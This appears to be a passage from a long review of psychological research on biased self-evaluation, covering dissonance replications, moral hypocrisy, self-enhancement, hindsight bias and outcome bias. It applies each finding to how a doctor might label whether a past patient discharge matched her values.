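Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of that experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 in the main analysis. Most laboratories told students that a university committee was considering a large rise in tuition fees and wanted arguments in favor. A third group of students wrote about other topics that a committee should look into. Students had up to five minutes to write. In nearly all the laboratories, they had given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier. The table shows the average ratings.

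| What students did | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterward (1–9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for it, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on other topics, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no effect on their opinions (d = −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.04). Arguing for the policy when they were free to refuse left students slightly less opposed to it than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34), though on average the students remained firmly against it. Nearly half of the one-point change also appeared among students who had not argued for the policy, so a study without that third group would have overstated the effect.

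Vaidis and colleagues also avoided a problem that resembles the free-choice artifact. Researchers have often excluded students who refuse to write the essay or who argue the wrong side. Those students probably hold the strongest views and are least likely to change them, so excluding them makes the remaining group look easier to sway. The team kept them in its main analysis and reached the same conclusions when it excluded them.

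The cause of the shift is still an open question. Sleegers, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, said that the shift tends to support the core hypothesis of dissonance theory. Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted and uncomfortable, which self-perception theory doesn't predict. But there is no evidence that this discomfort caused the shift. Among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students ended up supporting the policy less, and accounting for discomfort did not shrink the gap between the groups.

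The students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. If so, a hospital should be careful about asking doctors to justify a decision before they label it, because this, like the essay task, has people collect reasons on only one side.

### Disputes over the test

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who have long worked on dissonance theory, objected in a 2024 commentary that students in the "told to begin" group didn't feel especially constrained. Their average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so both groups may have felt free enough for dissonance to occur. The commentary also listed the pandemic, the length of the essays and an unrelated task at the start as possible reasons for the result. In their reply, Sleegers and colleagues agreed that students in this group felt freer than those in most earlier studies, but they found nine earlier experiments that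 had been reported as support for the theory even though the supposedly constrained participants felt freer still. They also argued that people in everyday life are almost always doing something beforehand, so an effect that a short unrelated task can abolish would rarely occur outside a laboratory.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalyzed the data by how free each student reported feeling instead of by which instructions they had received. Among students who had argued for the policy, only those who reported high freedom had shifted their opinion toward it. This fits the original theory, but it is a correlation. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong opinions may have felt less free to write against them and also been less likely to change them. Students also rated their freedom after giving their opinion, so those whose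 opinion had shifted toward the policy may have remembered the essay as more voluntary. The responsibility ratings in Carlson and colleagues' memory experiments have the same weakness.

Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann (2024) asked more generally what a failed replication should change. They noted that when large replications fail, results usually vary little between laboratories, and that a researcher's eminence does not predict success. Both facts make it harder to blame the failures on the setting or the experimenters. The older evidence is also weaker than its volume suggests. Sleegers and colleagues surveyed 104 essay experiments and found an average of about 17 people per condition, excluding their own. Detecting a typical effect in social psychology would take 86 per condition.

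Culture might still matter. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a registered report, outlines a plan to test with the same data whether the effects depend on how people define themselves and how individualistic their country is.

For self-labels, the dispute bears on whether people judge an action with less bias later if they were told to do it. The multilab result suggests that they may not. A doctor who discharged the man on her supervisor's orders, and had to explain to him why it was a good idea, might come to believe her own explanation. Carlson and colleagues found that having made the choice did matter when people remembered how they had divided money. But their assigned participants only moved a slider, while the students in the multilab study had to compose arguments.

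### When the label and the act agree

When doctors label a past action as matching their values, they may have acted on those values, or their judgment may have changed afterward to fit the action. Suppose doctors at two hospitals label 100 discharges per hospital. At the first, 80 discharges matched the doctors' values, and the doctors label all 100 correctly. At the second, only 60 matched, but the doctors rationalize 20 of the other 40 and label those as matches too. Doctors at both hospitals therefore report 80 matches, and collecting more of these labels wouldn't reveal the difference.

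The free-choice artifact also means that a change in ratings after a choice isn't always rationalization. Suppose the doctor rates respect for patients' wishes and medical caution both at 5 out of 7 when she takes the job, but her settled view is closer to 6 and 4. She discharges the man because of that view, and later rates the two values 6 and 4. A researcher could easily conclude that she had changed her values to suit the discharge, when she had acted on values that her first ratings measured badly.

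A value that someone stated before acting is therefore an imperfect reference standard, particularly if they stated it only once. If the doctor's label conflicts with the value she stated earlier, her judgment may have shifted, or her original statement may have been slightly wrong. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison like Chen and Risen's, and a later section describes how to build one for value labels.

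## Judging one's own conduct more leniently than other people's

The doctor may remember the discharge accurately, admit that she was glad to free a bed, and still say that it matched her value, even though she would have called it a violation if a colleague had done the same. Her mistake would then be applying the value less strictly to herself than to her colleague.

Psychologists study this leniency as moral hypocrisy, a term with two meanings. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains that people can do things they judge to be wrong, or they can judge others more harshly than themselves for the same act. Only the second is a bias in how people label their own actions. A doctor who condemns hurried discharges and then hurries one herself is a hypocrite in the first sense, but she labels her action correctly if she says it didn't match her values.

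### The easy task and the hard one

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, psychologists at Northeastern University, tested the second kind of hypocrisy by having participants assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. Begley's *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* describes a version with 94 people in which the easy task was looking for hidden images in a photo and the hard one was solving math and logic problems. Participants could make the assignment themselves or leave it to a random procedure. About 88% of participants in the 2007 experiment skipped the random procedure and took the easy task, according to Northeastern University (2007). They rated this as fairer than other participants rated the same act by a stranger.

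These ratings are close to self-labels, since people were judging something they had done minutes earlier. But the comparison has a weakness similar to the free-choice artifact. Only people who had taken the easy task could rate themselves for it, while those who rated a stranger may have included people who would have used the random procedure. Suppose such people make up 12% of those rating the stranger and score the act three points lower than everyone else on a seven-point scale. The stranger's average rating is then 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 points lower than the average self-rating, even though nobody has a double standard.

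A second experiment suggests that the gap between how people rate their own unfair acts and a stranger's doesn't come only from who is doing the rating. Valdesolo and DeSteno had some participants hold a string of digits in memory while they made their ratings. These participants rated their own act as just as unfair as a stranger's, according to Northeastern University (2008). The researchers concluded that people initially react to their own unfairness much as they would to anyone's, and then reason their way to a milder verdict.

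The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008), took this as a sign that moral reflection can deepen people's rationalizations instead of improving their behavior. If so, more time to think about the discharge might make the doctor's label less accurate.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, found a similar pattern with imagined acts. They asked 150 students in China to rate how acceptable transgressions would be if committed either by the student or by someone else. Students in the control group rated their own transgressions 0.50 points more acceptable than someone else's. The gap was 0.03 points among students memorizing a complicated string, and 1.01 among those who had just done a tiring exercise that involved naming the colors of printed words. A distracted doctor might therefore judge herself about as strictly as she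 judges others, while an exhausted one might be especially lenient with herself. However, the distracted and tired groups differed by about three standard deviations, which is implausibly large for an experiment of this kind. In a further study, distraction increased the gap when students were in a bad mood.

The evidence from real acts has not replicated well. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) repeated Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2007 experiment online with 610 people, compared with 76 in the original. Valdesolo and DeSteno had also sorted people into groups on a trivial basis, and found that they excused members of their own group as readily as themselves. In the replication, the researchers randomly labeled participants "overestimators" or "underestimators" after they estimated the number of dots on a screen. Leaving out those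 who had volunteered for the hard task, people generally rated even members of the other group as having acted as fairly as they had, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*.

This replication was mainly about groups, but a strong tendency to excuse oneself should have shown up too. FORRT lists no other replication of the 2007 study. Weiss and Burgmer (2021) point out in *Other-serving double standards* that only a few studies have found people judging themselves more leniently than strangers under neutral conditions (without, for example, first making them feel powerful). Two of the three they cite are by Valdesolo and DeSteno.

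### Good and bad acts in daily life

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) collected reports of real acts outside the laboratory for *Morality in everyday life*. They signaled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Participants sent 13,240 responses, and 29% described such an act.

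*Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014) found that people reported doing something moral about three times as often as something immoral, but heard about other people's bad deeds about 2.5 times as often as their good ones. This difference does not necessarily show that people excuse themselves and condemn others, because the participants were judging different acts. Hofmann and colleagues think the reason may be that bad behavior makes better gossip. Participants also reported that others had treated them well more often than badly, which suggests that they did not think poorly of everyone but themselves.

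The reports cover only the past hour, so people are unlikely to have forgotten much. Leniency could still affect the reports, since a person who has already excused something may not think of it as immoral and so may not report it. Researchers would need a second account of the same act, from someone who was there, to detect this.

### Feeling more moral than average

People also rate their own moral character above other people's. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked participants how well 30 traits described themselves and the average person, and how desirable each trait was. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their own honesty at 5.9 on average and the average person's at 4.4.

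Part of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others is reasonable, because they know less about others and so have reason to rate them more cautiously, closer to the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated how much of the gap this could justify. Their main analysis included 270 people.

For each extra point of desirability, people's ratings of themselves on moral traits rose by 0.76 points and their ratings of the average person rose by 0.21. A one-point difference in a person's own moral ratings went with a 0.85-point difference in the group's average self-ratings, so a person could estimate what the average person is like by multiplying her own ratings by 0.85 and adding a constant. By that rule, a slope of 0.21 for the average person would fit a slope of 0.21 / 0.85, or about 0.25, for oneself. The actual slope of 0.76 was about three times as steep.

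The table splits the gap for each kind of trait into the part that this reasoning justifies and the part that it doesn't.

| Traits | Total gap | Justified | Unjustified | People with an unjustified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality, such as honest or deceptive | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Agency, such as competent or lazy | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Sociability, such as warm or rude | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 50% |

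More than 90% of the moral gap was therefore unjustified. Tappin and McKay call this part irrational, meaning that people's ratings of themselves and of others are inconsistent. This inconsistency doesn't show which ratings are wrong, because the benchmark for the average person came from other participants' self-ratings. If everyone exaggerates their own honesty, the benchmark is too high as well. Tappin and McKay also note that it may be safer to underestimate a stranger's honesty than to overestimate it.

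Rating one's character is also different from labeling an act, since a woman who thinks she is unusually honest may readily admit that she lied yesterday. A high opinion of one's own morality doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, researchers made some participants feel morally superior and then had them assign tasks. Among these participants, those who cared most about being moral made better choices in public but were as likely as others to cheat in private.

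### What only the actor knows

Rai and Holyoak (2011) observe that calling someone a hypocrite assumes the two cases are essentially identical. They roughly are when two people take the same easy task in a laboratory, but two patient discharges are rarely so alike. The doctor also knows her intentions and other things the chart may omit, so a single disagreement with a colleague doesn't show who is wrong.

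Private knowledge is a weaker explanation for a gap that persists over many cases. Suppose a colleague reads 100 charts and estimates that 70 of the discharges matched the doctors' values. The doctors know more, so they may disagree with him about many individual cases. But what they know will sometimes count against them, as when a doctor remembers that she never checked whether the patient understood. If the colleague's estimate is right overall, the doctors should also arrive at about 70 matches. If they report 85, either they are too lenient or he is too strict, perhaps because he doesn't realize how often good conversations go unrecorded.

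Outside judges are biased too. *Being good to look good* argues that criticizing other people is an easy way to appear moral. It finds that people who describe themselves as highly moral are more likely to have a double standard if they care about their reputation. If this causes a gap between self-labels and outside labels, the gap comes from harsh outside labels, not lenient self-labels.

Other outside judges are too lenient. Chvaja, Kundt and Lang (2020), in *The Effects of Synchrony on Group Moral Hypocrisy*, had 129 students make hand movements, either alone or in time with a partner on video. The students then watched the partner ignore a random assignment to a hard task and take the easy one. Those who had moved in time with the partner rated the fairness of this choice 5.7 out of 9, while those who had moved alone rated it 4.5. If ten minutes of moving together can have this effect,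 a colleague who has worked beside the doctor for years is unlikely to be neutral.

Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a flower in an upcoming charity drive, and how many of their peers would. Of the students, 83% said they would, but they expected only 56% of their peers to. In the end, 43% bought one, so the students predicted their peers' behavior much more accurately than their own.

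Epley and Dunning (2006) later found that people's predictions about their own behavior were more biased than their predictions about others, but better at distinguishing those who would do something from those who wouldn't. Labels of past acts could have the same strengths and weaknesses. Suppose three discharges deserve ratings of 2, 4 and 6 out of 7. The doctor might rate them 3, 5 and 7, which is a point too high each time but in the right order. A panel with only a thin chart might rate all three 4, which is correct on average but does not distinguish between them.

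Simine Vazire (2010) compared people's ratings of their own personalities with their friends' ratings and checked both against tests and observed behavior. People judged their own anxiety, which is hard for others to see, more accurately than their friends did. Friends were better at judging intelligence and creativity, traits people have more reason to flatter themselves about.

This suggests asking the doctor whether she felt rushed, but asking the nurse or the patient whether the doctor listened. Vazire's outside judges were friends who knew the person well, so her findings offer less support for using a panel that has never seen the doctor at work.

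### When people judge themselves too harshly

People can also judge themselves more strictly than they judge others. In three studies with 1,019 people, Weiss and Burgmer asked participants to judge imagined transgressions, such as claiming pay for hours not worked or keeping too much change from a cashier. Participants judged these acts more leniently when they imagined a close friend or romantic partner committing them than when they imagined doing so themselves. For wrongs within the relationship, this difference was smaller among people who believed that one partner's gain was the other's loss.

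Mood and status can also change the direction of the bias. Polman and Ruttan (2012), in *Effects of anger, guilt, and envy on moral hypocrisy*, found that anger increased the double standard in favor of oneself, guilt eliminated it and envy reversed it. In experiments by Lammers and colleagues (2010), as described by Weiss and Burgmer, people who felt powerless judged themselves more strictly than they judged others, though this effect was less reliable than powerful people's bias in their own favor. A junior doctor might therefore be harder on herself than her department head is on himself. These studies mostly used imagined acts, and people who judge themselves more strictly than others aren't necessarily judging themselves wrongly. Guilt, for example, may have made people's judgments of themselves more accurate by bringing them into line with their judgments of others.

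Some evidence from real acts suggests that guilt is a poor measure of how wrong an act was. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, religious participants felt more guilt and embarrassment about their immoral acts than nonreligious participants did. But 249 independent judges who read descriptions of the acts rated the two groups' acts as equally wrong. A doctor who bases her label on how guilty she feels may therefore label the same patient discharge differently from a colleague who feels less guilt.

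Guilt may also lead people to recognize their own violations. In *Neural and Cognitive Signatures of Guilt Predict Hypocritical Blame*, Yu and colleagues (2022) had participants choose whether to earn more money by giving a stranger more electric shocks. At least a week later, participants rated how blameworthy the same choices were when someone else made them. Participants who had shown more signs of guilt while choosing blamed others more for choices they themselves would have made.

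Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, reanalyzed data from 61 of these participants and report that 97% were hypocritical to some degree. Their score multiplies the blame a person assigns by that person's own probability of making the harmful choice, so almost anyone who blames others at all scores above zero. Participants never rated their own choices, and given the signs of guilt, some might have condemned themselves too if asked.

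Depression and perfectionism can make people persistently too harsh in judging themselves. Excessive or inappropriate guilt is a standard diagnostic symptom of major depression, and psychologists often define perfectionism partly by overly critical self-evaluation. A doctor with either might answer "no" when asked whether a discharge matched her values, even though it fully respected her patient's wishes. Direct evidence of how much either affects the way people label specific past acts seems to be lacking.

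Culture may matter as well. Heine and Hamamura (2007) combined many studies of self-enhancement and found a strong tendency among Westerners to see themselves favorably, but none, on average, among East Asians. This difference may not extend to moral judgments. Tappin and McKay cite a survey covering 54 countries in which people consistently ranked honesty and fairness high among their own qualities, and the Chinese students in Sun and colleagues' study did excuse their own imagined transgressions. Researchers have not yet established whether people in different countries are equally lenient about their real actions.

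## Hindsight and outcome bias

The doctor could misremember, rationalize or excuse the discharge without ever learning what happened to the patient. If she does learn, the outcome may also change her label. Suppose the man has a heart attack in the second week and survives. The figure she gave him and her reasons for discharging him have not changed, but she may now answer "no" where she would otherwise have answered "yes."

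Hindsight bias would lower her verdict by making her remember the 2% risk as something she should have seen coming, while outcome bias would lower it even if she remembered the 2% exactly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that the biases can add up, because a bad result can lower a verdict both directly and by making the risk seem higher than it was.

A researcher could separate hindsight bias from outcome bias by asking the doctor what risk she had estimated and checking her answer against the chart. If the chart records 2% but she remembers 10%, her memory shows hindsight bias. If she correctly remembers 2% but rates this discharge below an identical one that ended well, her rating shows outcome bias.

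Hindsight bias could be especially hard to notice in a label about informed wishes. The doctor told the man the chance was 2%. If she later believes the signs had pointed to 10%, she will think she misinformed him and conclude that his wish was uninformed and that she broke her value. Her reasoning is sound, so she has little cause to doubt the memory it starts from.

### Fischhoff's experiments

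Much of the research on hindsight bias follows the designs in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. Some students were told nothing more, while others read that one of these outcomes had occurred. Fischhoff gave each outcome to a different group, so most of these reports were false.

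The students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage. Those who had read no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, and those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Believing they knew the outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. The passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Our doctor might likewise look back at a slightly odd electrocardiogram and give it more importance than it had on the evening of the discharge.

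These students did not necessarily make a mistake. Someone who hears that the British won has learned something about such wars, and nobody can say what the true chances were in a war that happened once. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the result. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who did not know it. In another experiment, 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. These results are harder to explain as learning, because the students were trying to answer as someone who did not know the outcome would.

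Fischhoff also describes a study with Ruth Beyth that comes closer to self-labeling, because participants reported on their own past judgments. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates, which the researchers had on record. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. However, they had not made any decision that they could be blamed for.

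Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, call these two approaches the hypothetical design and the memory design. Either could work for patient discharges.

| Design | What people do | How researchers measure the bias | Version for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Estimate a probability, learn the result, then recall the estimate | Recalled estimate minus original estimate | Compare the risk she remembers with the 2% in the chart |
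| Hypothetical | Learn the result, then estimate as if they did not know it | Their estimate minus that of people who do not know the result | Compare her estimate with those of colleagues who read the chart without its ending |

The memory design is better suited to self-labels, because colleagues may differ from the doctor for reasons unrelated to the result. But it only works if someone wrote the estimate down.

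### How large the bias is

Hindsight bias is modest on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know a result will rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35.

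Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which are about facts such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for case histories and real events, which are more like a patient discharge. They also found smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. The average of 0.39 may therefore be somewhat too high for a doctor looking back at a case, though the studies compared may differ in other ways.

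Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failures and a successful replication of the second experiment by Chen and colleagues (2021), who found an average effect of d = 0.60 among 890 people. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not (pooled d = 0.12). The other, by Pinto (2024), is probably an earlier report of the same work, since its title and main finding are nearly identical. The meta-analyses make it likely that hindsight bias exists, but these results suggest that its size can vary a lot even when researchers use the same task.

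### Three beliefs about the past

People who say they knew it all along may mean several things. In *How many hindsight biases are there?*, Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008) divide hindsight bias into misremembering one's prediction, feeling that the result was inevitable, and feeling that it was foreseeable. The doctor might wrongly recall telling the man that his risk was 10%. She might believe that a heart attack was inevitable with arteries like his, or that she could have foreseen it.

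These beliefs bias her label in different directions. If she thinks the heart attack was foreseeable, she has reason to blame herself. If she thinks it was inevitable, keeping him overnight might have changed little, which sounds more like an excuse. If she remembers telling him 10%, she will think he chose after a much graver warning than he got, and the discharge may even seem to match her value better.

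In studies of political elections, Blank and colleagues found essentially no correlation between misremembered predictions and feelings of foreseeability. The two usually differed in size and sometimes in direction. In *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, Blank and Nestler studied 101 people's reactions to Leipzig's failed bid to host the Olympic Games. As the title indicates, the failure could seem both inevitable and unforeseeable.

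Roese and Vohs arrange the three as levels. In their model, thinking you could have foreseen an event tends to make it seem inevitable, but an event can seem inevitable without your feeling that you could have foreseen it. The Leipzig result fits this model, though Roese and Vohs say the evidence for the levels is still sparse.

The levels also have partly different causes. Memory errors arise mainly because people absorb new information into what they already know. The new information strengthens the knowledge that agrees with it, and the earlier state of mind becomes hard to recover. The sense that an outcome was inevitable depends more on having a good explanation. Once the doctor can connect the odd electrocardiogram to the blocked artery and the heart attack, other outcomes are harder to imagine. A surprising result can increase the bias if people find an explanation for it.

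Learning about other cases can also cause hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) in which people misremembered their estimates for some objects after learning the true values of others in the same domain. Their estimates for new objects also improved, so the bias may be partly a side effect of learning. A doctor who spends a month seeing how other chest pain patients fare might misremember how she rated an earlier patient's risk, even if nobody tells her what happened to him. Hiding the outcome of an action from the person labeling it would not prevent this kind of error.

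The doctor can still learn from the heart attack. Roese and Vohs distinguish between using a result to guide present and future decisions, which is ordinary learning, and using it to judge what someone should have known beforehand. She might reasonably order a second test for the next similar patient even if she wasn't wrong to send this one home.

### When the failure is one's own

Fischhoff's students had no stake in the Gurkha war, but a doctor whose patient had a heart attack has a stake in whether she should have foreseen it. Thinking "I should have known" admits fault, while "nobody could have seen it coming" is more comfortable. Her wish to protect herself might therefore weaken hindsight bias or even reverse it, so that she remembers the risk as 1%.

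Some studies of people with something at stake support this. Mark and Mellor (1991) found that laid-off workers judged the layoff less foreseeable than unaffected members of their community did. Louie (1999) had students decide whether to buy a company's stock and then told them whether the price had risen or fallen. Only students whose decision turned out well showed hindsight bias. Although the students had little to be ashamed of, Louie's study is closer to self-labeling because they had made a choice, while the workers were judging something that had happened to them.

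It's unclear how strong this motive usually is. *The hindsight bias* concluded from the pattern of effects across studies that the main causes are probably cognitive rather than motivational. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) argues that the bias makes people too harsh on themselves as well as others, because they imagine they knew things they learned only later.

*Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016) describes how this can happen in medical training. In the example, a medical student treats a simulated patient who complains of nausea and dizziness but has normal vital signs. The patient's blood pressure falls, recovers briefly and then collapses. The student calls for help only after the patient's heart stops. Afterward, he watches a recording with his classmates and tells them that he should have called much earlier. The instructor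 agrees.

But while the patient was only dizzy, calling for help would have meant losing the only other person in the room. The student was also unsure of the diagnosis, and his treatment might have worked. Motavalli and Nestel offer the case as an example and not as data, but it does show someone judging his own action unfavorably. The setting may have encouraged that, since students are supposed to admit faults in a debriefing.

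Depression seems to push people toward self-blame too. In two experiments in *Hindsight bias in depression*, participants imagined themselves in everyday situations that ended well or badly. Those with more depressive symptoms judged the bad endings, but not the good ones, as more foreseeable and inevitable, and remembered gloomier expectations when things ended badly. Seda and colleagues found no link with depression, but they used Fischhoff's neutral historical and clinical passages, which give readers nothing to blame themselves for.

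Two doctors who each discharged a patient at a 2% risk of a heart attack could misremember that risk in opposite directions after both patients had one. If one doctor recalls 0.5% and the other 3.5%, both are wrong, but their errors cancel out in the average.

### Judging a decision by its result

To isolate outcome bias, researchers must keep the result from changing people's beliefs about the risk. Baron and Hershey did this by stating the odds. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including one about a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in another.

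The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The design may have understated the bias, because each student judged both versions of a case, though not one after the other, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

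Baron and Hershey afterward asked eight of these students whether a decision's result should count in rating it. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated decisions higher when the results were good. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the results, but the ratings of all four showed outcome bias.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online and analyzed answers from 692 people. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could notice that the versions differed only in the result.

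| Who decided on the operation | Average rating, patient lived | Average rating, patient died | Effect of the result (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large, about two to three times the average for hindsight bias. They are hard to interpret as pure bias because most participants thought results should count. When asked whether results should count, participants in every group gave an average answer above 4 on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes." They answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings. Others may have taken "evaluate the decision" to include how it turned out.

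The 44 people who said that the result definitely or probably should not count still rated the decision higher when the patient lived (1.71 against 0.96, d = 0.64). This is the clearest sign of bias in the replication, because these people were breaking their own rule, but the group was so small that the confidence interval for d is wide (0.21 to 1.08).

Neither study included people who rated the decision without knowing the result. The gap could therefore come from successes making decisions look better, deaths making them look worse, or both. The difference would matter to a developer because, in a department where 98% of discharges end well, a boost from good results would affect nearly every label, while a penalty for bad results would affect one in fifty.

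### Ruling out other explanations

Readers of the bypass case could wonder whether the physician was also a poor surgeon or knew something the description left out. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore told 29 students that someone else would operate and that the physician had no information beyond the description. They also excluded ratings from students who thought the result should count. Decisions with good results still scored 2.9 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30, but this was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who understand the situation and reject judging by results may therefore be much less biased than the replication's large effects suggest. Letting students judge both versions, as in the first experiment, may also have reduced the effect.

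The result of an option that wasn't chosen can also affect how people rate a decision. In an experiment with gambles, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his choice of the $200 at 15.1 on the same scale if the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. Doctors rarely find out what would have happened if they had decided differently, but someone labeling her own investments for a personal assistant can easily look up the price of the stock she didn't buy.

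In some versions of Baron and Hershey's last experiment, the student who made the worse decision won. The 111 participants, also students, imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. Half the cards in one deck were red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In these versions, the other student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a losing black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a winning red card.

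The participants' trust, however, tended to follow the outcome. After wins, 13 became more willing to let this student make further choices for them and one became less willing. After losses, three became more willing and 12 less. The participants were taking a course on decision-making that Baron taught.

### Whose decisions people judged

No participants in these experiments judged their own decisions. Aiyer and colleagues say the original study compared "self or other" as decision-makers, but the people making the decisions in its medical cases were physicians and patients, and no participant imagined being either one. Baron and Hershey say they did not test whether people judge their own decisions by results.

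The experiments came closest to testing self-assessment in cases where the patient made the decision himself. Outcomes affected ratings of those decisions less than ratings of physicians' decisions (0.48 points against 0.80 in the first experiment), and Aiyer and colleagues found the same pattern. People may be more forgiving of someone who risks his own life. But the raters were still outsiders, and the doctor has to label a decision about somebody else's life.

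Other research gives indirect support for outcome bias in self-labels. Baron and Hershey cite dissonance experiments from the 1970s in which consequences that people could not have foreseen affected how much they said they had enjoyed a task, or how far they agreed with opinions expressed in it. Aiyer and colleagues cite Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), who found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it revealed almost nothing. The coaches were responding to the results of their own decisions, in a job where the stakes are high. However, a coach may change the lineup after a narrow loss to satisfy owners and fans, without believing that the old one was a mistake.

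Good and bad outcomes may bias self-labels unequally. A doctor has a motive to take credit for good results and blame bad ones on luck. If that motive is strong, good results would raise her labels more than bad results would lower them. The experiments on other people's decisions can't test this, because their participants had no personal stake in the decisions they judged.

### When a result is fair evidence

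Baron and Hershey object only to giving a result weight when the judge already has all the information that the decision-maker had. Someone without that information may have little besides the result to go on, and bad decisions do lead to bad results more often than good ones do.

How much weight an outcome deserves depends on the rates involved. Suppose 80% of a department's discharges are careful, and a serious cardiac event follows 2% of the careful ones and 6% of the careless ones. Out of 1,000 discharges, the department can expect the following.

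| | Cardiac event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Careless | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

A colleague who knows only that the patient had a cardiac event should lower the probability that the discharge was careful from 0.80 to 0.57 (16/28). If the patient had no event, the probability rises only to 0.81 (784/972). A reviewer who judged all 1,000 discharges by their results would mislabel 16 careful ones as careless and 188 careless ones as careful.

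The doctor has more evidence than her colleague because she was there and may remember which tests she read and what she considered. By Bayes' rule, a bad result multiplies the odds that she was careful by 0.02/0.06, or one-third, and a good result multiplies them by 0.98/0.94, or about 1.04. How much the result changes her judgment depends on how sure she already is.

| Confidence that the discharge was careful | After a cardiac event | After no event |
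|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 81% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% |
| 99% | 97% | 99% |

Someone who remembers exactly what she knew and considered should therefore hardly change her label. But a lower label isn't always a sign of bias. If the doctor can't remember whether she read the second troponin result, she is partly in her colleague's position, and the heart attack gives her some reason to suspect that she didn't. If she was 95% sure of her care, she could reasonably drop to 86%, but dropping to 50% would give the heart attack too much weight.

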